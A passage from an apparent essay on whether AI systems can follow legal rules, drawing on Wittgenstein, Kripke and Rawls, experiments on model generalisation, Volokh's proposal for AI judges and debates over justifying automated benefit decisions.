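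Kerr and Mathen accept that a machine might be functionally able to do a judge's work, but they doubt that it could follow rules or adopt the internal perspective that people expect of a judge. They think a robot programmed to believe it is human cannot form the moral intent that gives an oath of office its meaning. They also regard justifying a ruling as a moral activity that requires the judge to belong to the community whose disputes are being settled. In Axios's *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Kerr said that "the process is the point of the exercise". According to Kate Klonick's review in Jotwell's *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, Kerr and Mathen's story is meant to show the absurdity of any project that would displace humans from judging.

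But the story may count against the conclusion drawn from it. If following a rule depends on training and custom, the robot has had plenty of both. Teachers marked its essays, other judges disputed its drafts, and lawyers held it to its earlier opinions. *Robots and Rule-following* argues that Wittgenstein cared about a machine's history and environment as well as its behaviour, and this robot has nearly the same history and environment as a human judge. The surgeons discovered only what was inside it. Anyone who concludes from this that it never followed a rule is treating rule-following as something hidden inside the judge, a view Wittgenstein attacked.

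Kerr and Mathen could reply that the robot was never really a member of the community, because people accepted it under a false belief. That would be a good reason to remove the robot from the court, but it is less clear why people's false belief would change what the robot was doing when it applied a precedent in an earlier case. Existing AI systems, however, have no such history. A language model learns from an enormous record of other people's arguments, and its developers then correct it in a separate process. If history matters, the case against these systems is stronger than the case against the robot.

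### Do language models only match regularities?

On the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, people who make a claim take on a commitment. Others can ask them for reasons, hold them to what follows from the claim, and stop trusting them if they cannot defend it. Understanding a claim means being able to take part in this practice.

Brandom rejects two simpler accounts of rules. "Regulism" says following a rule means consulting a formulation of it at every step, which leads to Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations. "Regularism" says it just means behaving regularly, which leaves no difference between being bound by a rule and happening to match it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models only behave regularly. Training adjusts them to reproduce statistical patterns in text. Later feedback alters the patterns, but on this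 view it does not make a model responsive to standards of good reasoning *as* standards. Chatbots give reasons, answer challenges and withdraw claims, but Sambrotta calls this a simulation of assertion because they undertake no commitment.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives the most uncompromising version of this argument. He says that a speaker can undertake a commitment only from a social position in which others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker bears the consequences. Because this position is not an ability, he says that no behaviour could prove that a model has it, however capable the model is. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

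The best reply is that this argument combines the claim that models are not answerable for what they say with the claim that only statistical associations between words guide their outputs. The second could be false even if the first is true. A system trained to predict text might learn which statements follow from which, because this helps it predict how an argument continues. On Sellars's account, children also begin with conditioning, and nobody infers that adults never get beyond it. Finding out whether a model has got beyond it requires testing the model.

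That leaves answerability. A claimant can appeal against a model's refusal and the office can reverse it, but the office cannot discipline the model, and a person has to answer for the mistake. This difference matters to the claimant, and Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it also affects when the outputs of machines can serve as reasons for belief. But it does not tell her whether the savings limit influenced the decision to refuse her claim. On Fenoglio's view, two models with identical weights could differ in whether they follow rules, just because one of them works in a society that holds machines to account. The "because" in "because the rule requires it" can therefore mean either that the decider has a certain standing among other people or that the rule makes a difference to the decision, and experiments can test only the latter.

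*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on both. Artificial agents that started with no language were rewarded for succeeding at a shared task, and they came to use particular tokens consistently to signal their own state. According to the paper, these signals meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game: regular use in a coordinated activity, with public criteria of correctness. Sambrotta could answer that a reward is not a criticism, and that treating the agents' regular behaviour as rule-following is just regularism again. The experiment does show that machines can develop a shared, checkable usage without anyone first writing down a rule for it.

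### Plus and quus

The argument that models have only learned from examples faces a larger difficulty, which Saul Kripke set out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have added many pairs of numbers, but never a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

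$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Your past answers fit both addition and quaddition. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 if "plus" means addition, but challenges you to find a fact about you that makes it true that you meant addition and not quaddition. Saying that you learned to add by counting doesn't meet the challenge, because your past use of "count" also covers only small numbers, and the sceptic can reinterpret that word in the same way. Remembering how it felt to mean "plus" doesn't help either, since a feeling does not contain the answers to infinitely many sums.

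The savings limit can serve as the example instead of addition. Suppose an office has never had a claim from anyone with more than £100,000 in savings. All its past decisions fit the rule "refuse anyone with more than £16,000", but they also fit the rule "refuse anyone with more than £16,000, unless they have more than £100,000". If a model is trained on those decisions, nothing in its training data rules out the second rule.

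The clerk's past decisions do not rule it out either. He can point to the written guidance, which says "more than £16,000" and mentions no exception, but the sceptic will ask what makes it true that he understands "more than" in the ordinary way. If having only a finite record of examples shows that a machine cannot follow a rule, it shows the same about the clerk. A critic of machine judges therefore has to give an answer to Kripke that works for people and show that it fails for machines.

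### Two answers to Kripke

The *dispositional* answer says that you meant addition because of how you were disposed to respond. Even before anyone asked you to add 68 and 57, you were disposed to answer 125. Kripke makes three objections. Your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to think about in a lifetime. Some of your dispositions are to make mistakes, and a person who regularly forgets to carry is still trying to add. Finally, a fact about what you *would* say does not seem to settle what you *should* say.

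A trained model's dispositions are unusually clear, because anyone with a copy can run it on as many inputs as they like, including claims that no office has ever received. So if the dispositional answer works, some models could follow rules, and researchers could partly map which ones. But the problem of mistakes becomes acute. The postcode classifier would pay a claimant with £18,000 who lives outside the district. This could be a misapplication of the savings limit or a correct application of a different rule about postcodes. If the classifier's dispositions define its rule, it cannot misapply that rule. To say that it made a mistake, we need a separate standard, such as the legislation or its designers' intentions.

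Kripke's own answer appeals to the community. He holds that no fact about a person alone makes it true that they mean addition. Other people are entitled to say that someone is adding if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying so of a pupil who keeps answering 5. Many commentators doubt that Wittgenstein held this view. John McDowell, for example, reads him as rejecting the assumption that creates the paradox, which is that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. On McDowell's reading, someone brought up in the practice of adding understands what "plus" means without having to interpret it.

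On the communal answer, a trained model's deployment matters as much as its design. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that an ongoing practice of correction holds human speakers to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. That seems right about benchmarks, but the case is less clear for a model in a benefits office, where claimants appeal, officials overturn its decisions, and developers may use those corrections to retrain it. Barman and colleagues also observe that a community's practice settles which answer is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it. For example, two clerks could both satisfy their colleagues for years, one by reading the guidance and the other by copying a colleague's answers.

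### How far does a learned pattern extend?

Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's challenge into a set of tests. They reasoned that a model that has learned addition should be able to add numbers longer than those in its training data. Like people, it might make more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but its accuracy should not collapse.

Researchers trained several language models on sums of numbers up to a maximum length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, gave exactly the right answer to 98.6% of new sums within that range. Its accuracy fell to 13.6% at 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% at 33 or 34. This looks much like quus, with the boundary at 30 digits instead of at the number 57. But the models may fail partly because they have trouble reading long numbers. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, an aid that helped it line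 up the columns of digits but contained no information about carrying. Its accuracy rose from zero to 73% at one or two digits past its training range, and from zero to 34% at three or four.

Another test separated getting an answer from finding the general method. In one school problem, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then apply it to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each, for a total of $3,485. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost the same, 91.6% and 90.2%, when they solved 214 of these second problems directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger quantities, the formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

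In the most relevant test, the researchers gave each model a procedure for adding numbers one column at a time and asked it to write down every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right, but it recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, the model complied with the rules of arithmetic without correctly carrying out the procedure it was given.

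These were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network), so we can't infer from their scores what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. The method also has a limit, which the researchers recognise. A model that added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly would still have produced a finite record, and Kripke's sceptic could still invent a function that departed from addition at 1,001 digits. Such tests can show that a model has learned something narrower than the rule, but no test of a model or a human being can answer the sceptic.

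### Networks trained on legal rules

Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* contrasts two ways of teaching a rule. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, while another takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy has to work out which details matter, such as whether he must use the same hand or put the hat under the seat. A network that learns from past decisions is in the same position as the second boy.

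Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, tested what such a network picks up. They repeated an experiment that Trevor Bench-Capon published in 1993, which used an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. Applicants qualify if they meet all six conditions:

- They are of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
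- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the United Kingdom.
- Their savings are within a limit of £3,000.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The researchers generated artificial applicants, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones, and labelled them according to the conditions; half of them qualified. The researchers then trained small neural networks on 2,400 cases and tested them on new cases of the same kind. The networks classified about 99% of these correctly.

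The researchers then used test applicants who met every condition except, possibly, one. When only age and sex could decide the case, accuracy was between 50% and 53%. When only the distance rule could decide it, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. In Bench-Capon's original experiment, the networks had approved every applicant in the distance test. So a network could be right 99% of the time without using a third of the conditions.

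In the original study's training data, applicants who did not qualify failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions. Checking only four conditions would have been enough to decide 98.95% of the cases correctly, so the networks could reach high accuracy in training without learning the other two.

To change this, the researchers used "near-miss" training data, in which every unsuccessful applicant failed exactly one condition. The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output).

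| Training data | Ordinary cases | Near misses | Age and sex only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 near-miss cases | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 near-miss cases | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

A small set of well-chosen examples helped the networks learn the two missing conditions far more than twenty times as many ordinary ones did. With 50,000 near-miss cases, the networks also began approving women at 60 and men at 65, as the rule requires. Bench-Capon's networks had begun approving them at about 45 and 50, even after near-miss training. In a simplified version of the benefit, with only the age and distance conditions, networks learned both almost perfectly from either kind of data. The networks could therefore learn these conditions, but the ordinary data for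 the full version had made them unnecessary.

Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real law. Under the Dutch civil code, whether someone must pay for damage depends partly on whether the act is imputable to them, for example because they were at fault. The researchers reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks with one or two hidden layers made no errors when trained on all of these cases. Networks trained on only about 35% of them still scored 98% to 99% on a general test. But when the act was not imputable and every other condition for liability was met, networks with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875, when the correct output was 0. Their output depended little on imputability, so they would have made people pay for damage that the law did not attribute to them.

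The experiments used small networks and invented cases, and the researchers could write near-miss examples only because they already knew the rule. In many areas of law, nobody could list the conditions so neatly. Still, the results show why a court should not accept high accuracy as evidence that a system follows the law. They also show that partial compliance can result from the choice of examples and that better examples can largely correct it, which is a reason not to treat it as a permanent defect of machine learning.

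### Telling following from complying

We can know that a clerk is following a rule without knowing whether he is thinking of it. Hart remarks that chess players and drivers at a red light often respond directly, without thinking of the rule. We can tell that they are applying it because they would cite it if challenged, and they criticise departures from it, including their own. This suggests looking at three kinds of behaviour in both people and machines.

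The most obvious evidence that a system follows a rule is its behaviour on unusual cases, where the rule and the features that usually accompany it would give different results. The clerk refuses a claimant with £18,000 wherever she lives, while the postcode classifier's decision depends on her postcode. Steging and colleagues' near misses work in the same way, because a single condition decides the outcome of each. But a tester has to think of the right cases, and each case excludes only some of the rival rules, so a system might pass a hundred tests about postcodes and still depend on the claimant's surname.

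Changing the rule is a more direct test, because the facts of the case can stay the same. If the government raises the savings limit to £20,000, a clerk who follows the rule will start paying the claimant with £18,000 as soon as he hears about it. The classifier will keep refusing her until someone retrains it on new decisions, and the hybrid system will keep refusing her until a programmer edits the limit in its code. A language model that receives the guidance with each file could change at once. Testers can rule out memory by making the change strange enough, for example by telling the model to refuse everyone with *less* than £16,000. A model that kept applying the familiar limit would be relying on its training instead of the rule it was given.

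Passing once is not enough. Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a simple procedure for deciding whether all the numbers in a list were positive: assume that they are, read from left to right, and change the answer on finding an exception. The instruction improved its results on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A model can respond to a stated rule in easy cases and lose hold of it in harder ones, so a tester should vary the difficulty along with the rule. (People also lose their place in long lists, which is one reason that offices use checklists.)

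The last kind of behaviour is correcting one's own errors. A clerk who rereads an old file and sees that he paid someone with £18,000 in savings can recognise the mistake without anyone pointing it out. He is using the rule as a standard for judging his own decision, not just acting out of habit. Chatbots withdraw claims when users object, but that alone is weak evidence of following a rule, since a system that gave way to every objection would be following the user. A fairer test would be to give the system a mix of correct and incorrect decisions, ask it to review them all, and challenge some of each. A system that followed the savings limit would reverse the wrong decisions and stand by the right ones, even when challenged.

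These tests would not satisfy Fenoglio, who holds that following a rule requires a standing that behaviour cannot demonstrate. They would not satisfy Kant either, because an ambitious clerk could pass every test while caring only about promotion. The tests address the more modest question of whether the rule affects what the decider does. Even then, some doubt remains, because a substitute for the rule might match it in every case anyone tries, and ruling that out would require evidence from inside the network.

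## The view that good supporting reasons are enough

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that nobody needs to look inside the network. He asks an AI judge to give reasons that support its decision, and says he has carefully avoided asking it to explain why it reached that decision. A true explanation might be of little use to litigants anyway, because it might be only that the network applied certain mathematical transformations to numbers drawn from the case file.

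Volokh treats rule-following the same way. Kerr and Mathen had objected that a machine cannot really follow rules, and he answers with two imaginary judges. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens each one against the binding precedents. Volokh would choose between them based only on the quality of their opinions, appointing the judge whose opinions expert readers find more consistent with the law.

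### The Henry Test

This view needs some way to tell good opinions from bad ones. Volokh proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the machine's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The organisers would test questions of fact with cases in which they already know the truth, and the experts would judge answers to questions of law by which opinions persuade them.

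Clients want their lawyers to be persuasive. Volokh's most controversial step is to apply the same test to judges. A program that could write winning briefs could write the best argument for each possible result, then choose the result with the most persuasive one. He distinguishes admiring an argument from being persuaded by it. Readers who are persuaded believe that the judge got the case right, and he thinks it would be odd for them to add that the judge is still bad at judging.

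This design answers part of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's complaint, because the arguments cause the verdict rather than being written afterwards to defend it. If the argument for Tom had been more persuasive than the argument for Chris, Tom would have won. But Volokh's principle is more permissive than his design, since it would also accept a model that outputs "Refused" first and a paragraph afterwards, as long as the paragraph was good enough. And even in his design, the outcome depends on how persuasive each argument is, which matches its quality only to the extent that readers can tell good arguments from bad ones.

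### How a judge finds a decision and how she justifies it

Lawyers had a version of this debate long before computers. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that he decided difficult cases by waiting for a hunch. Some of the legal realists, who doubted that rules had much influence on judges, concluded that written opinions were mostly for show. Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that they had confused how a judge reaches a decision with how she justifies it.

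Wasserstrom imagined a scientist who announces a vaccine against cancer and says he found it by writing a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. Nobody would accept this story as evidence that the vaccine works, but if the vaccine then succeeded in trials, the way he found it would not count against it. Philosophers of science draw the same distinction between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". For Wasserstrom, a judicial opinion belongs to the context of justification. It does not report what went through the judge's mind, so a judge who started from a hunch can still justify her ruling. A defender of AI judges can argue that a machine's ruling can likewise be justified even if the machine started from a correlation.

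But the vaccine comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The scientist has to test the vaccine before giving it to anyone, and if it fails he draws again from the hat. A judge can likewise abandon a hunch when she finds no good legal argument for it. The reasons then affect which decisions survive, even though they did not suggest those decisions. A system that would write an equally fluent defence of any verdict has not tested its verdict. Wasserstrom's distinction shows that a decision with a disreputable origin can still be well justified, but not that a well-written opinion is enough to justify it.

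### Persuasive text without legal reasoning

Language models can now write opinions of roughly the kind Volokh imagined. The American appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Anthropic's model Claude the files of real cases, asked it for judicial opinions, and concluded that such models are good enough for judges to use. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, draw the opposite conclusion from experiments like his. They argue that society accepts judges' opinions because an opinion normally reflects principled reasoning from the legal materials to a conclusion. A model can produce persuasive text without doing that reasoning, so the text is no longer good evidence that anyone has done it.

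Grimmelmann and colleagues describe two gaps that supporters of these methods would have to close. The first is reliability, because small changes to a model, its settings or the wording of a question can reverse the model's answer, often in ways that would change who wins. The second is whether the method measures the right thing. For example, asking an enormous sample of breakfast cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is would produce a very precise answer, but it would be worthless as a measure of the sun's temperature. They do not claim that machines could never close these gaps, and they take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties.

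Volokh could reply that he supports only programs that pass his test, but the test as he describes it might miss the first gap. Suppose a model writes a persuasive opinion in favour of Chris, but would have written an equally persuasive one in favour of Tom if the lawyers had described the facts in a different order. A panel that saw only one of these opinions, whichever it was, would think the model had got the case right. To detect the problem, the organisers would have to run each case many times, varying irrelevant details, and see whether the verdict changed.

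Volokh already recommends a check of this sort for prejudice. Testers would give the program the same facts twice, changing only details such as a witness's race or sex. They could extend the check to every irrelevant change they could think of. But then they would be investigating what makes a difference to the decision, and judging by output was appealing because it would make that investigation unnecessary.

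### Justifiability in place of explainability

In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu take a similar view of automated decisions in general. They argue that a right to a justification is what matters to the people affected, and that a justification needs only normative reasons. An explanation would also have to supply the motivating reasons, and they doubt that anyone can extract those from a large model.

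First, they separate trust from understanding. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Trust in medicines depends more on clinical trials and the credibility of regulators. Understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust either. They imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donor organs that weighs all the right factors but also slightly penalises patients who drive red sports cars. A patient who understood this program would trust it less.

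They then compare reviewing a machine's decision to hearing an appeal. An American appeal court examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion. It doesn't usually ask whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor was really moved by sympathy for the police.

The main example Babic and colleagues give is a patient whom a program has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would refer to factors such as how much each patient needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long each patient could expect to live. It might also exclude race and religion, whatever the consequences. Suppose there are 50 otherwise healthy Black patients in their twenties and 50 white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the program places every white patient first. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify that queue. If coin flips had produced it, someone might at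 least defend the procedure as neutral. They think a random procedure could be right for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in normal times. So a justification may concern the process, the pattern of outcomes, or both.

Unlike Volokh, who would let the program write the justification, they say that people generally should write it, because a model cannot settle from data how to choose between competing values. If a system refused a benefits claim, a fluent paragraph from that system would not be enough for them. Someone at the benefits office would have to be willing to defend the refusal.

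### From fool's gold to justification

Two of the three, Babic and Cohen, had earlier criticized after-the-fact explanations. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) calls tools such as LIME "insincere-by-design". In its example, a judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk tells him that this was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk does not know whether the judge cared about diplomas. Everyone who got parole might also have been wearing a blue T-shirt, and a program that searches only for patterns could not tell which explanation was more sensible.

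Babic and Cohen suggest that the clerk could more honestly say that he doesn't know why the judge refused parole, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds and a diploma might have helped. The later paper turns this answer into a general proposal. The two papers are consistent, because the clerk was wrong to present a possible ground as the actual one, and someone who offers a justification makes no claim about the actual ground.

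But one of the earlier complaints still applies. The prisoner might spend a year earning a diploma, apply again, and discover that the judge gives diplomas no weight. He can learn from good supporting reasons why a refusal would be acceptable, but not what would lead to a different result.

Babic and colleagues make a larger concession in a footnote to the later paper. They say that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would of course be relevant to an appeal judge. But if only the quality of the supporting reasons mattered, a bribe would be irrelevant whenever the ruling was correct. Volokh makes a similar allowance when he tests for racial prejudice. Both positions therefore seem to be that a decision needs good supporting reasons and must not be based on certain things, such as a bribe or the claimant's race. This is still weaker than requiring a well-founded decision, and weaker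 than the rules in some legal systems that stop officials from defending a decision with reasons they thought of later. But someone still has to find out what the decision was based on, at least well enough to exclude the forbidden grounds.

### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's answer to Volokh

Ebrahimi Afrouzi begins his answer by observing that supporting reasons are easy to find. Suppose an AI system prints only "Tom must pay". A passing lawyer might think of an excellent argument for that result, but her argument would not become the basis of the ruling. He thinks the same would be true if the system printed the argument itself. Tom could still point out that the system actually relied on patterns in text.

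Volokh could accept this and say that the basis of a ruling should no longer matter. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this proposal should be taken very seriously because people might gain a lot from quick, cheap and accurate courts. He calls it "Holmesian", after the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described the law as prophecies of what courts will do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives two arguments against adopting it.

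Human judges' opinions often fail to justify their rulings completely. A losing party who finds the opinion unconvincing still has some reason to accept the ruling, because it came from a process that is legitimate partly because judges decide on normative grounds. An AI court could not make up for a weak opinion in this way, so it would have to rely on its printed reasons alone, some of which would be bad.

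The second argument applies even when the printed reasons are good. In many cases nobody knows the right outcome in advance, and there may not be one. For example, a court might be able to justify several different awards of damages, or none of them fully. A legal process then has to settle which outcome is right, and the outcome is right partly because it came from a process that people can defend against the alternatives. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that people can defend deciding by reasons in this way, but not deciding by correlations, at least when deciding by reasons is available. An argument written afterwards for one acceptable award cannot supply this defence, since someone could have written an equally good argument for another.

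He also considers a compromise in which an AI ruling counts as law only if someone sincerely justifies it to the parties. That person would have to consider the case from scratch, which would make the AI ruling redundant. Restricting this review to appeals would not help, because every losing party could appeal on the ground that the ruling had no proper basis. In practice, tired or overworked judges might simply approve whatever the machine had written.

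The point about open cases is the strongest part of this answer, since it explains why the basis of a decision could matter even when every word of the opinion is good. But it doesn't apply to the £16,000 savings limit, where the rule and the claimant's bank balance fix the right outcome before anyone decides. Where the outcome is open, Volokh could still defend an AI court in advance on other grounds, such as treating similar cases alike or being affordable to people who cannot pay for a long lawsuit. Babic and colleagues allow that even a lottery can sometimes be defensible. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to show that deciding by reasons is worth more than all these advantages, and he mostly assumes this in his argument about process.

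### Proofs that no person wrote

Mathematics is a good test of the idea that origins don't matter, because the right answer is fixed in advance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. They would prove the theorem even if their text had come out of Wasserstrom's hat, so nobody needs to know whether the model wrote one line *because of* the line before it.

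Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, disagree. They distinguish being justified in believing a theorem from having *mathematical* justification for it. An expert's word can justify a belief without being a proof. So can the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a large number is almost certainly prime, with as small a chance of error as the user likes. Philosophers have proposed several things that a proof might add, including that a person can survey and grasp it as a whole and that an expert will be convinced just by considering its steps.

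Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs from language models can never provide this kind of justification, however reliable the models become. They use a version of Kripke's paradox to argue that a model might have learned concepts slightly different from ours, so its past success never guarantees that the next line of a proof will be correct. They think that having people check complex proofs is largely an illusory remedy. Models write in a confident, professional style even when they are wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to find than a person's. Tanswell and Berg borrow the phrase "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow for an arrangement in which a machine leads and a person supports it. They say that computer checking cannot provide the missing justification either.

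Their argument works well against accepting a theorem on a model's output alone, but it is much weaker against accepting a proof that Lean has checked. Lean doesn't rely on the model's concepts, so a step that used a deviant idea of addition would fail. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but that is far less work than reading the whole proof. Readers may also finish the proof without understanding why the theorem is true, which is a real loss, though long human proofs can have the same defect. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to take in.

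In mathematics, the origin of a set of reasons sometimes doesn't matter at all, partly because a valid proof of a statement rules out a valid proof of its opposite. Competent lawyers, however, can often write respectable opinions on both sides of a case. The savings limit is closer to mathematics in this respect than most law is.

A reader can also adopt the proof. Anyone who follows it, or who relies on the check, can believe the theorem on good evidence, so the belief is well-founded even if nothing like reasoning took place in the model. Similarly, if an official checked a model's paragraph and refused the claim on the ground it gave, the refusal would be hers, and it would be well-founded. These examples show that reasons can come from anywhere, but not that a decision is justified when nobody, human or machine, has relied on them.

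### Juries

Juries create a difficulty for Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because they decide serious cases without giving reasons. Jurors deliberate in secret, and they may vote the same way for different reasons. He calls this the only objection he may need to keep worrying about, and he sketches three replies without claiming that any fully succeeds.

He could say that juries decide only questions of fact, and that only questions of law need a normative basis. A juror would then resemble an economist making a forecast, and he accepts that an AI juror would be no worse in this respect. But American juries also decide clearly normative questions. Volokh notes, for example, that they judge whether someone behaved reasonably, set punitive damages and, in six states, sentence offenders.

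Another reply is that each juror's vote has a normative basis even if the verdict as a whole has none. To get from the votes to the verdict, he suggests either relaxing the requirement or treating the jury as if it had a single rationale, much as the law treats a company as a person. That rationale could be largely fictional. If six jurors think that a driver was speeding and the other six think that she ran a red light, all twelve may find her careless, though neither ground has a majority. A legal system that accepts an invented rationale for a jury's verdict needs to explain why it should refuse one from a machine.

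In his last reply, he explains that when a judge later finds reasons to uphold a jury's verdict, the jurors did have normative grounds for it, although they kept them secret, whereas an AI system had no such grounds for its decision.

Almost any jury would meet his low standard, so this reply is the most promising of the three. But it makes the difference between a jury and a machine depend on an assumption about jurors' minds, and no one can check that assumption in a particular case because juries deliberate in secret.

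Ebrahimi Afrouzi says he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries if all three replies fail. The argument would still cover almost all cases, since fewer than 0.6% of civil cases and 3% of criminal cases filed in the reporting American states reach a jury trial, according to court statistics that Volokh cites.

Juries don't straightforwardly support Volokh's view, though, because he wants an AI judge to give good reasons and a jury gives none. If people are right to accept verdicts, it must be because of how jury trials are set up, including how courts select jurors, what evidence jurors may hear, how the judge instructs them and how many of them must agree. Each verdict is then justified because trial by jury is a justified practice.

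### Reasons for adopting a system

John Rawls described this structure in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). A son asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, and the father says that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father might answer that it protects the public. The first answer justifies an act within a practice by the rules of that practice, while the second justifies the practice itself by its benefits. Rawls thought that people go wrong when they give the second kind of answer to the first kind of question. For example, a baseball batter who has had three strikes cannot ask for a fourth because it would be best on the whole.

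For machines, this suggests that the normative reasons can belong to the people who adopt a system. Ministers might choose a model because it makes fewer mistakes than clerks and answers claimants in a day instead of a month. They actually act on those reasons, so their choice can be well-founded. Each decision is then justified because it comes from a system they were right to choose, and nobody has to find reasons inside the model. Babic and colleagues come close to this view when they say a justification should cover the expected benefits and harms of using a system.

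Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, and its clerks get 3% wrong while the model would get 1% wrong. Adopting the model would prevent 2,000 mistakes, which is a very good reason to adopt it. But the model would still make 1,000 mistakes, and one of them is refusing a claimant who has £10,000 in savings and meets every other condition.

The ministers' reasons may explain why it was fair to expose her to some risk of error, but they do not justify refusing her. The father's first answer referred to something the man had done. No such answer is available here, because no rule of the benefit supports this refusal. Even someone who thinks supporting reasons are enough must therefore call the refusal unjustified. Telling her that the system is right 99% of the time is a mistake like asking for a fourth strike, because it uses a reason for having the system to defend a decision in a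 single case.

The office owes her the money and a realistic way of getting the decision changed. If a letter said that she has £18,000, she could answer with a bank statement, but this would help only if the correction could change the result. If the model would refuse her again and produce a different reason, she could disprove one letter after another and never be paid. An office that cannot rule this out should have a person decide her claim again from the beginning.

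In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not in itself a moral concern, except in special circumstances. Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites them for the view that automated hiring need not meet his requirement. An employer who rejects someone because of a quirk in a program has made a poor choice, but the applicant can usually apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman worry more that if many employers use the same program, or programs trained on the same data, the quirk can shut one person out of a whole field of work. One remedy they discuss is to introduce some randomness, so that the same people are not rejected every time.

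A benefits office is clearly a special circumstance, because an eligible claimant has a right to the payment and no other office to try. Clerks also make different mistakes, so someone whom one clerk wrongly refuses may succeed with another, but a single model may refuse the same kind of claimant every time. In the example, the 1,000 mistakes could almost all affect people with one unusual sort of pension. Volokh sees a related danger in letting one program decide every case in a jurisdiction, mainly because of hacking and hidden glitches. He suggests using several independently designed programs and, for questions of fact, requiring all or most of them to agree.

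### Reasons that make a decision seem fair

Governments also have a practical motive for attaching reasons to automated decisions, because people like to be given reasons. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) ran an online experiment with 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities, involving an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student who had applied for a master's course.

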